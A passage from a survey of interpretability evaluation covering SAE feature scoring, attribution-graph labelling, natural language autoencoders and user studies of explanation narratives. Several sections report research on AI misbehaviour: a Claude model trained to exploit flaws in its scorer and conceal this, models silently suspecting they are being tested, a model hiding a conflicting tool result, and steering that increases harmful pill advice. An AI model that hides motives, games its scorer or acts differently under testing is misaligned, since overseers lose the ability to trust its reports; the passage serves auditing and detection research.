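Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove more generally that data on when a feature is active and what the model then outputs do not always determine what changing the feature would do. The change may move the activations in a direction that ordinary text never moves them. A gradient supplies the missing information. When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with only 17 to 35 percent for a linear model fitted to the features' activity. Gradients are therefore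 the better basis for choosing features to control a model, with descriptions serving only as labels.

### Agents that run experiments

MAIA, an agent for vision models, can test its own guesses, unlike an explainer that receives a fixed set of examples. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the agent receives a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to, and writes short programs that fetch the images with the highest activations, generate new images from a text prompt, or edit existing ones. It reads the resulting activations and decides what to try next. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, for instance, the agent can replace the grass with sand and see whether the activation falls.

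To compare descriptions, MAIA's developers had a language model write prompts for images that, according to each description, should or should not activate the neuron, and measured the difference in activation. They also built artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. For these, people clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by human experimenters with the same tools. *AnyBottle* (2026) labels visual concepts with a MAIA agent, which can run up to 25 rounds of experiments before it must answer.

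Editing an image separates possible causes of activation that always appear together in the data, which adding more top-activating examples cannot do. But the agent also decides when the evidence is sufficient, so it may stop without running experiments that matter.

### High scores without reading the description

A language model that scores a description is supposed to read it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule could do using only information about how the software had built the test items, without the description or the text.

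The main test used stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. A typical run for GPT-2 small has 20 texts that activate the feature and 5 that do not. In an active text, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of that text's maximum. An inactive text has no such tokens, so the software marks tokens at random. The number of random marks is the average number of active tokens per active text, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens below the 0.3 threshold, so inactive texts get more marks than active ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

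A rule can exploit this by answering "no" when a text has the number of marks given to inactive texts, and "yes" otherwise. In one run, every inactive text had two marks and every active text had one, so the rule got all 25 texts right. The table compares such rules with language models that read the descriptions. The first three rows give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on active texts and the accuracy on inactive texts. The last row gives a correlation.

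| Test items | Rule that ignores the description | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | Count marks, knowing the number on inactive texts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 other features | Count marks, without knowing that number | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Count marks, knowing the number on inactive texts | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| GPT-2 XL, 400 neurons from Bills and colleagues | Predict activity only in the first five texts in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 |

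The second row is the fairest comparison, because the rule in the first row uses a number that the language models did not have. On Gemma, a rule without that number did not clearly beat the language models. In the last row, GPT-4 did not have the order of the file, so the result shows only that a score of 0.160 is easy to beat.

The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software has a different flaw. It always marks the same position in inactive texts, so a rule that checks only this position scores 0.978.

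These results don't prove that the language models relied on the pattern of marks. Chen rebuilt the GPT-2 items so that active and inactive texts had the same pattern. The rules then scored at chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Language models can also score by using what the descriptions say. On fresh texts cut at random points, the commercial model Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given descriptions shuffled among features. An open 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.194 and 0.019.

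The study therefore casts doubt on the level of the scores. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is weaker evidence for a description than it seems, because a rule that doesn't use the description can get 0.90. Researchers mostly use the scores to compare SAEs or explainers, and Chen does not show that any published ranking is wrong. Jev ranked 49 features similarly on the stored texts and on the fresh ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Removing the cues barely changed the one published difference between two SAEs that Chen could recheck. These results offer limited reassurance, because the ranking test used one scorer and failed to detect a cue that Chen had planted. The runs also don't record which tokens the software marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from its code.

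Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the description, cutting texts at random points, and marking active and inactive texts in the same way. For simulation, researchers should also report how accurate the predictions are within each text, since a simulator can get part of its score just by telling active texts from inactive ones.

### Features from random networks

The weight-randomisation test for saliency maps has a counterpart for SAE features. Chen cites two 2026 studies, by Heap and others and by Korznikov and others, which found that SAEs trained on random transformers, or given random feature directions, score close to ordinary ones. A likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to particular tokens, and a feature that is active on the word "the" is easy to describe whether or not it came from training. A high score therefore shows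 that a feature's activity follows a pattern that can be described, but not that the model learned that pattern.

Measuring features' effects on the output may better distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights. When Paulo and colleagues described features by how amplifying them changed the model's text, the trained SAE scored clearly higher.

### Finding the source of a bad description

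A low score can mean that the explainer missed a pattern or that the feature has no pattern to find. The remedies differ, since a better prompt may fix a poor description but only a new SAE can fix a poor feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool that helps people tell these cases apart. For each of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, it shows activating texts and descriptions by three language models, along with their scores for detection, fuzzing and similarity of meaning. Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest:

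| Category | Share of features, by expert |
|---|---|
| Well explained | 45–51% |
| Noisy: the activating texts have no common pattern | 43–46% |
| Description misses a shared word or spelling | 0.4–7% |
| Description misses a shared topic or tone | 1–4% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | under 0.5% |

The last category is the hardest to notice because each description can be accurate. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

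These percentages are rough. Each expert assigned a final category to only about 100 features by hand. On 233 features that one of the researchers labelled with help from a language model, the experts' results had an average F1 of only 0.37 to 0.41 across the five categories, hardly better than the 0.36 of a rule based mainly on the scores. The classifier caused most of the errors, since the experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. But the rule's errors were more dangerous, because it classed 58 percent of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10 percent, while the experts identified 67 to 87 percent.

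All three experts agreed that noisy features were the main problem, which suggests retraining the SAE before rewriting any prompts. However, they judged the features only by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in the same model that had no simple description in terms of its inputs, but made the model write words about reputation. By the standards of *DECODE*, a feature like that could easily count as noise. The researchers acknowledge that such features may need a separate category. Amplifying each supposedly noisy feature before discarding it would show how many of them there are.

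## Describing attribution graphs and whole activations in words

A language model's answer can depend on hundreds of neurons or learned features, and labels for each one don't explain how they work together. An attribution graph shows how they work together to produce one output. Its nodes are the internal parts that contributed to the output, and its edges are their effects on one another. Researchers usually sort the nodes into groups and name each group by hand, which can take one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Two pipelines from 2026 use language models to do this work. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe a model's whole activation vector at one token in a few short paragraphs, rather than describing individual neurons or features.

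### Computing an attribution graph

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *ADAG* computes the graph from the model's own neurons:

1. Run the model on the prompt and add up the five highest logits. This sum is the target.
2. Make the backward pass linear, using rules from relevance propagation. Each nonlinear function becomes a fixed multiplier, so a function that turned 2 into 1.5 on this prompt multiplies by 0.75. Attention weights become constants, and two quantities that the network multiplies each get half the gradient.
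3. Score each neuron m at each token by its activation times its gradient, α = m × ∂target/∂m.
4. Prune the neurons that score below a threshold, here 0.5 percent of the target.
5. Compute edge weights between the remaining parts in a similar way.

For the loan applicant with all three marks, the target is the risk score of 1.5. Neuron h2 has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. Neuron h1 is inactive, so it scores 0 and pruning removes it. The remaining graph runs from the missed payment and the short history through h2 to the output. High debt is missing, as it was with gradient times input, because it acts only through h1. If the attention weights are held constant, attribution graphs also leave out why the model attended to one token rather than another.

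Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount how Lindsey and others tested the Dallas example on Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". To check whether the answer depended on this feature, the researchers suppressed it and inserted one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

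The features in that study came from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model with more readable parts. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a graph of the imitation may not describe the original. The California test reduces this worry because the original model produced the new answer. *ADAG* does not use an imitation and leaves the forward pass unchanged, but its linear backward pass is valid only for the prompt it came from.

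### ADAG

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly may not reveal what it does in a particular answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, *ADAG* found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. It therefore computes two profiles for each neuron on each prompt:

- **Input profile.** For each earlier token i, xᵢ × ∂m/∂xᵢ, which is the token's contribution to the neuron's activation.
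- **Output profile.** For each likely next token j, m × ∂(logit j)/∂m, which is the neuron's contribution to that token's logit.

The software then measures the similarity of two neurons' input profiles (a) and of their output profiles (b), on a scale from −1 to 1. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two as 2ab / (a + b). A clustering algorithm groups the neurons using these combined similarities. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens (0.9) but push the output in somewhat opposing directions (−0.3) get a similarity of 0, where a simple average would give 0.3. This keeps neurons with opposing effects out of the same group, because those effects would partly cancel when someone switched the group off.

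An explainer and a simulator then label each group's average input profile, and another pair does the same for its output profile. The software drafts several labels, keeps the one with the highest correlation between simulated and real scores, and has another language model summarise the two winning labels. To compare these labels with human ones, the researchers used eight groups that people had assembled by hand for the Dallas example:

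| Labels written by | Mean correlation, inputs | Mean correlation, outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Language model, best of 20 drafts | 0.774 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model, because the software chose the best of the model's 20 drafts using the same score reported in the table. The averages also hide large differences, such as for the group "say Austin", where the language model's input label scored 0.437 and the expert's scored 0.665. The study covers only eight groups from one example, so it shows that automatic labels can be competitive, but not that they are generally better.

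Switching off groups gives more direct evidence. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Switching off the group "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Switching off the group "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead.

Labels were less reliable in a harder case, a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give harmful advice about taking leftover pills. The researchers switched groups off or doubled their activity, and another language model judged 50 answers for each change. Without changes, 28 percent of the answers were harmful.

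| Label | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The label "pills safety redirect" correctly suggests that the group prevents harmful answers. But the label "unsafe pill advice framing" might lead someone who wanted safer answers to switch that group off, and doing so doubled the share of harmful answers. The group "urgent medication reminders" seems to be responsible for following instructions in general, which its label doesn't suggest.

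Researchers still choose the prompts, the pruning threshold and the number of groups, which was 64 for the questions about capitals and 20 for the advice about pills.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) replaces the profiles and clustering with prompts to GPT-5 mini, a small commercial language model. It uses transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges or drops groups.

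The researchers tested this on 100 questions with an intermediate step, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two, and in the last the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it. The questions are easy in one respect, because a known intermediate step such as "Texas" is also an obvious name for a group.

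The researchers scored the groups of features in two ways, using 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In both tests, a language model was given a description of a group. In one, it had to pick out one of the group's features from ten feature descriptions, and in the other, it had to pick out five activating texts from ten.

| Groups | Correct feature picked | Correct texts picked |
|---|---|---|
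| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Made by the pipeline from the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The advantage in picking features is partly circular, because the pipeline groups features by their descriptions, so members of a group will have similar descriptions even if those descriptions are wrong. The two performed equally well on the test with real texts, which is more informative.

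A heavily pruned graph costs about 5 cents to annotate, and a graph with about 585 features costs about 60 cents. These low costs make it practical to search for behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. The researchers annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves. They found two worth presenting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork" while features for rivers were active, although the prompt didn't mention water. When it continued writing, it named a river.

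People still choose the pruning threshold and write the instructions that define a useful group and an interesting graph. The pipeline ignores the edges and each feature's layer and position in the prompt, so it discards most of the graph's structure. Its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found.

### Natural language autoencoders

Both pipelines depend on having useful parts to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this dependence by training two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h from one layer in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of the vector from that description alone. The training objective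 is to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a small error. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so both copies start by training on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each token. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from this style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result by the fraction of variance explained:

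FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the mean over many activations. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, for three Claude models.

### Good reconstruction with false sentences

The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. In the loan network, the hidden activations (h1, h2) take only three values: (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the verbalizer called them "red", "green" and "blue", the reconstructor could recover them perfectly once it had learned the code. It could also recover (0, 1) perfectly from "a missed payment and a short history, from an applicant in Leeds", as long as it ignored the town.

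Šekrst and Geld argue that a description only has to identify an activation, not explain what it does. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the phrase about Dallas indicates how the model reached "Austin". If both phrases led to the same reconstruction, training would not favor either. By their argument, a high reconstruction score can't establish that the descriptions are right, though it doesn't follow that they are usually wrong.

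Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning. But many of the descriptions' statements about the input text were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, statements about themes were accurate 64 percent of the time, statements about people and other entities 28 percent, and statements about details 24 percent.

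The rate of false statements stayed about the same during training. Deleting a true statement harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes. This advice is based on statements about the input text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether it also works for statements about the model's reasoning.

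### Editing a description to change the output

The reconstructor lets researchers test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and rebuilt activations from both versions. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's real activation. The intended change occurred about half the time, with some odd endings such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

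That edit may just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common than a random change to the activation did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but point out that the activation might represent the instructions rather than a belief about them. The setting was also fragile, and the original behaviour didn't seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

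### Auditing Claude

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, and an attribution graph supported this.

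It is harder to confirm that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of suspicion in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations in the sample. The model never voiced the suspicion in the destructive coding test. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing moved the rate in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial wording would produce the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the rates as useful only for comparisons, because a transcript counts if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens indicates suspicion.

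They also gave an auditing agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that the researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 percent without it. The choice of layer helped, because the researchers used one where earlier work had located a relevant feature. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention the motive directly, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

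### Retraining and outside tests

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but started the training with false summaries written by Claude instead of sensible ones.

| Initial summaries | FVE at the end | Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | Plausible statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
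| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Here, a statement is plausible if it is true of the input text. Both autoencoders rebuilt the activations about equally well, even though 99.3 percent of the second one's statements were implausible. A likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the final word correctly. When the researchers kept only the last paragraph of each sensible summary, which is about that word, the reconstruction score still reached 0.67. Reinforcement learning did remove irrelevant content, such as an added sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The study used a small model and a fifth of the usual documents, so its error rates are probably higher than Claude's would be. Its main point doesn't depend on the exact rates, because the two autoencoders had nearly the same reconstruction score.

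*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) audited a released autoencoder for the same model by replacing single statements with false ones. Only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific statements had a detectable effect on reconstruction, though the true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose content was fully known. In all five runs, the two halves developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in Claude, but their paraphrase tests do not rule out a code that survives rewording.

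Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the round trip from activation to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

Another test is whether a description helps to predict behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected answers from two open models and measured which prompt edits changed them. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict the effects of such edits. Neither descriptions from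 autoencoders nor SAE features gave it an advantage over reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

The descriptions can still contain new information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from the autoencoder's descriptions than from the text itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between an original model and one trained to conceal a word, and recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

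Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false statements in the descriptions by supplying activations from several layers and from earlier tokens, and by rewarding true statements during the last 50 training steps. Rewarding accuracy throughout training had made the descriptions vague. They found that longer training improved reconstruction but made the descriptions worse at revealing how the model solved a maths problem.

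### Cost, checks and accumulated error

| Route | Cost | What can be checked | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a graph by hand | One to two hours per graph | Effect of changing a group | Groups and names |
| *ADAG* | Extra gradients and several draft labels per group | Label against profiles; effect of changing a group | Prompts, pruning, number of groups |
| *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* | About 5 to 60 cents per graph | Label against texts; effect of changing a group | Pruning, instructions, which graphs to read |
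| Natural language autoencoder | Costly training, then about 500 tokens per activation | Statements about the input; effect of editing a description | Layer, tokens, initial summaries |

Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Even after training, they consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The graph pipelines need no such training if suitable features already exist, but each graph covers only one output. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer a public demonstration and report that a verbalizer sometimes produces passable labels for SAE features. This could reduce the resources needed for labeling, although they cannot explain why it works.

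Errors can build up when one description depends on another. In the search through Wikipedia graphs, GPT-5 mini described features, grouped them by those descriptions, and passed the groups to a model that rated the graph. If each step were right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. In practice the errors are not independent. One bad description in a group of ten may do little harm, but if all ten leave out the same detail, the later steps cannot restore it, which may be what happened with the arithmetic labels.

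*ADAG* has a shorter chain of steps because it groups neurons numerically before describing the groups. Its final summary still combines two labels, either of which may be wrong. An autoencoder writes its description directly from the activation, but mistakes in the initial summaries can persist through training, as the experiment with false summaries showed. An auditing agent then adds another step by condensing hundreds of descriptions into a report.

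It makes sense to test the final label by changing the group or activation it describes, since this test doesn't rely on the earlier descriptions. The test also needs a prediction that would fail if the label were wrong. For example, replacing Texas with California should make the model answer "Sacramento". A drop in the model's measured suspicion that it is being tested when prompts are realistic is harder to interpret, because many different accounts of what the model represents could explain it.

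## Measuring whether readers decide better

An accurate explanation doesn't necessarily help the person who reads it. A loan officer can read a correct account of a risk score, find it clear, and still approve the wrong applicants. To learn whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give people decisions with known answers, include some wrong advice, and count the mistakes. Many studies of prose explanations only ask people what they think of the text.

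### Opinions, predictions and decisions

Studies of explanations measure at least six different things:

| Measure | What it would mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Liking | Does the officer find the explanation clear or convincing? |
| Perceived understanding | Does the officer feel that they understand the model? |
| Trust | Does the officer believe that the score is right? |
| Simulatability | Can the officer predict what the model will do with another application? |
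| Reliance | How often does the officer follow the model's advice when it is right, and when it is wrong? |
| Accuracy | How often does the officer make the right decision? |

Researchers measure liking, perceived understanding and trust with rating scales, but to measure simulatability, reliance and accuracy they have to set tasks whose answers they know. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an officer who has memorised the loan network's eight scores can predict its output perfectly without knowing which applicants will repay.

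Changes in reliance can also make accuracy misleading. Suppose a share p of the model's yes/no recommendations is right, and the officer follows a share r of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones. Then

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Suppose an officer makes yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is right 80 percent of the time (p = 0.8). The officer follows 80 percent of the correct recommendations (r = 0.8) and 60 percent of the wrong ones (w = 0.6), and so decides correctly 72 percent of the time. If a narrative raises both r and w by 0.1, accuracy rises to 78 percent, although the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad. Following every recommendation would give 80 percent. If the model were right only half the time, the same narrative would leave accuracy unchanged at 60 percent. A study therefore needs to report r and w separately, and to compare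 the final decisions with those of the person alone and the model alone.

### A control text about a different case

A study of loan narratives could assign officers at random to five groups:

| What the officers see | Compare with | Effect this isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Application | – | – |
| Application and risk score | Application | The prediction |
| Application, score and attribution table | Application and score | The attributions |
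| All of these and a narrative about this applicant | The group with the table but no narrative | The narrative |
| All of these and a narrative about a different applicant | The group with the right narrative | The narrative's content, apart from the presence of fluent text |

The narrative about a different applicant is a control text, with the usual length and style but no information about the case. If officers feel equally confident with either narrative, their confidence probably doesn't come from the content. But a careful officer may notice that the control text mentions a missed payment that isn't in the application, so the result also depends on how closely officers read.

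An experiment can also use a poor explanation of the right case as its control. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts saw explanations either from established methods such as LIME or from an improvised method that the researchers expected to lead to worse decisions.

### The record for plain attributions

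Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that earlier studies had reported gains from explanations on tasks where the model was much better than people. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0 percent of the time.

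Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some participants saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually words LIME had highlighted. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had written or adapted from a preparation book.

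On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw highlights. The model alone was right 84 percent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On book reviews, explanations also helped when the model was wrong.

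*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real card transactions, half of them fraudulent. With only the transaction data, the analysts were right 62.0 percent of the time. Adding the model's score lowered this to 51.0 percent, and adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or a similar method called TreeInterpreter brought it to between 56.5 and 59.7 percent. Accuracy with explanations did not differ significantly from accuracy with the data alone or with the data and score. Decisions took 60 seconds with the data alone and 43 to 50 seconds with explanations. Of the three methods, the analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were least accurate with it.

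This study's design weakens its evidence against explanations. Jesus and colleagues used only transactions the model was uncertain about, so the model's scores gave the analysts little information. All three analysts also worked through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

Saliency maps helped in experiments by Senoner and others on factory inspection and medical imaging. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, describe these as among the few tests with domain experts on real tasks. In the factory, a heatmap showed inspectors where the model had detected a possible fault on a circuit board. According to a summary that Truss and colleagues showed their own participants, the inspectors' balanced accuracy was 96.3 percent with heatmaps and 88.6 percent without. An inspector can check the highlighted area for a visible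 fault, but a list of contributions to a fraud score doesn't help an analyst confirm that a customer committed fraud.

### What people think of narratives

Martens and colleagues ran four surveys on XAIstories, their system for turning SHAP values and counterfactuals into prose. Lay readers found the SHAP narratives convincing in 93.2 percent of cases. In a separate survey, 68 people answered questions about a credit model, each once with a narrative and once with a SHAP plot:

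| Question | Narrative | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% (difference not significant) |
| Would you lend to this person? (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The narratives evidently helped people who couldn't read the plots. The 50-point difference on the first question probably overstates the benefit, because the prompt required every narrative to end with a summary. The lending question measures agreement with the model, so it can't show whether anyone made better decisions.

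In another of these surveys, most readers found GPT-4's explanations of misclassified images at least as convincing as their own, even when GPT-4 had no information about which part of the image had changed the prediction. The share was 75.4 percent with that information and 66.8 percent without it.

Truss and colleagues measured perceived understanding and trust. They showed 128 people seven visual explanations, including SHAP and LIME charts and heatmaps, once alone and once with text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated statements such as "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more. An earlier run with 63 people and text by GPT-4o gave similar results.

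The study did not test whether participants understood the charts correctly or measure any decisions, and it had no control text. The text for the circuit-board heatmap included the statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy to 96.3 percent, which gives readers a reason to trust the model even if they learn nothing about the picture. This example had the largest rise in perceived understanding and one of the two largest rises in trust. The results show that people respond well to the text, but they do not show whether the higher trust is justified.

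### Narratives and decisions

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect people's decisions. Participants identified dog breeds with help from an image classifier, and saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap alone or a heatmap with a narrative by GPT-4o. The narratives made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but did not improve overall accuracy. They also made people more likely to accept the classifier's wrong predictions.

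In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether narratives that had scored well for text quality in their factorial study were also useful. The forecasts were again of a household's weekly electricity use. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives, and they made 2,730 judgments in all. Readers saw the SHAP values and the forecasting model's typical error both with and without a narrative, except in the training task, where the forecast being judged never had a narrative.

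| Task for the language model | Correct without a narrative | Correct with a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the experiment with a control text | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with a narrative about another week) |
| Predict how the forecast moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
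| Recognise a forecast from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from abnormal inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the fall from 30 to 15 percent was clearly significant. Lukassen and colleagues created the abnormal inputs by making the household's recent electricity use far too low for winter or far too high for summer. The narrator described the resulting attributions as if they made sense. The judges called more forecasts reliable when they had a narrative, whether the inputs were normal or not. This is the same pattern as people accepting more advice regardless of whether it is right.

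Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that having a narrative raises confidence regardless of its content. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with a control narrative about another week. The rise with the control narrative narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so the data are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it.

The lack of improvement on the other tasks is weaker evidence about human readers, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can read a table of SHAP values and get little new from a paraphrase of it. A person who can't read the table has more to gain, as the XAIstories survey showed. Estimating the error is also an odd test of a narrative based on attributions, because SHAP values describe how the model reached its forecast, not how far off it is. The result for abnormal inputs is more worrying, since Naiseh and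 colleagues found that narratives made people accept more wrong predictions too.

### Language models that explain their own answers

When a chatbot explains its own answer, no separate method has computed what the answer depended on. The explanation may not match how the chatbot reached the answer, but a reader can still judge whether the reasons given support it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. The model was right about 70 percent of the time. The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. They then made their own decision and learned whether it was right.

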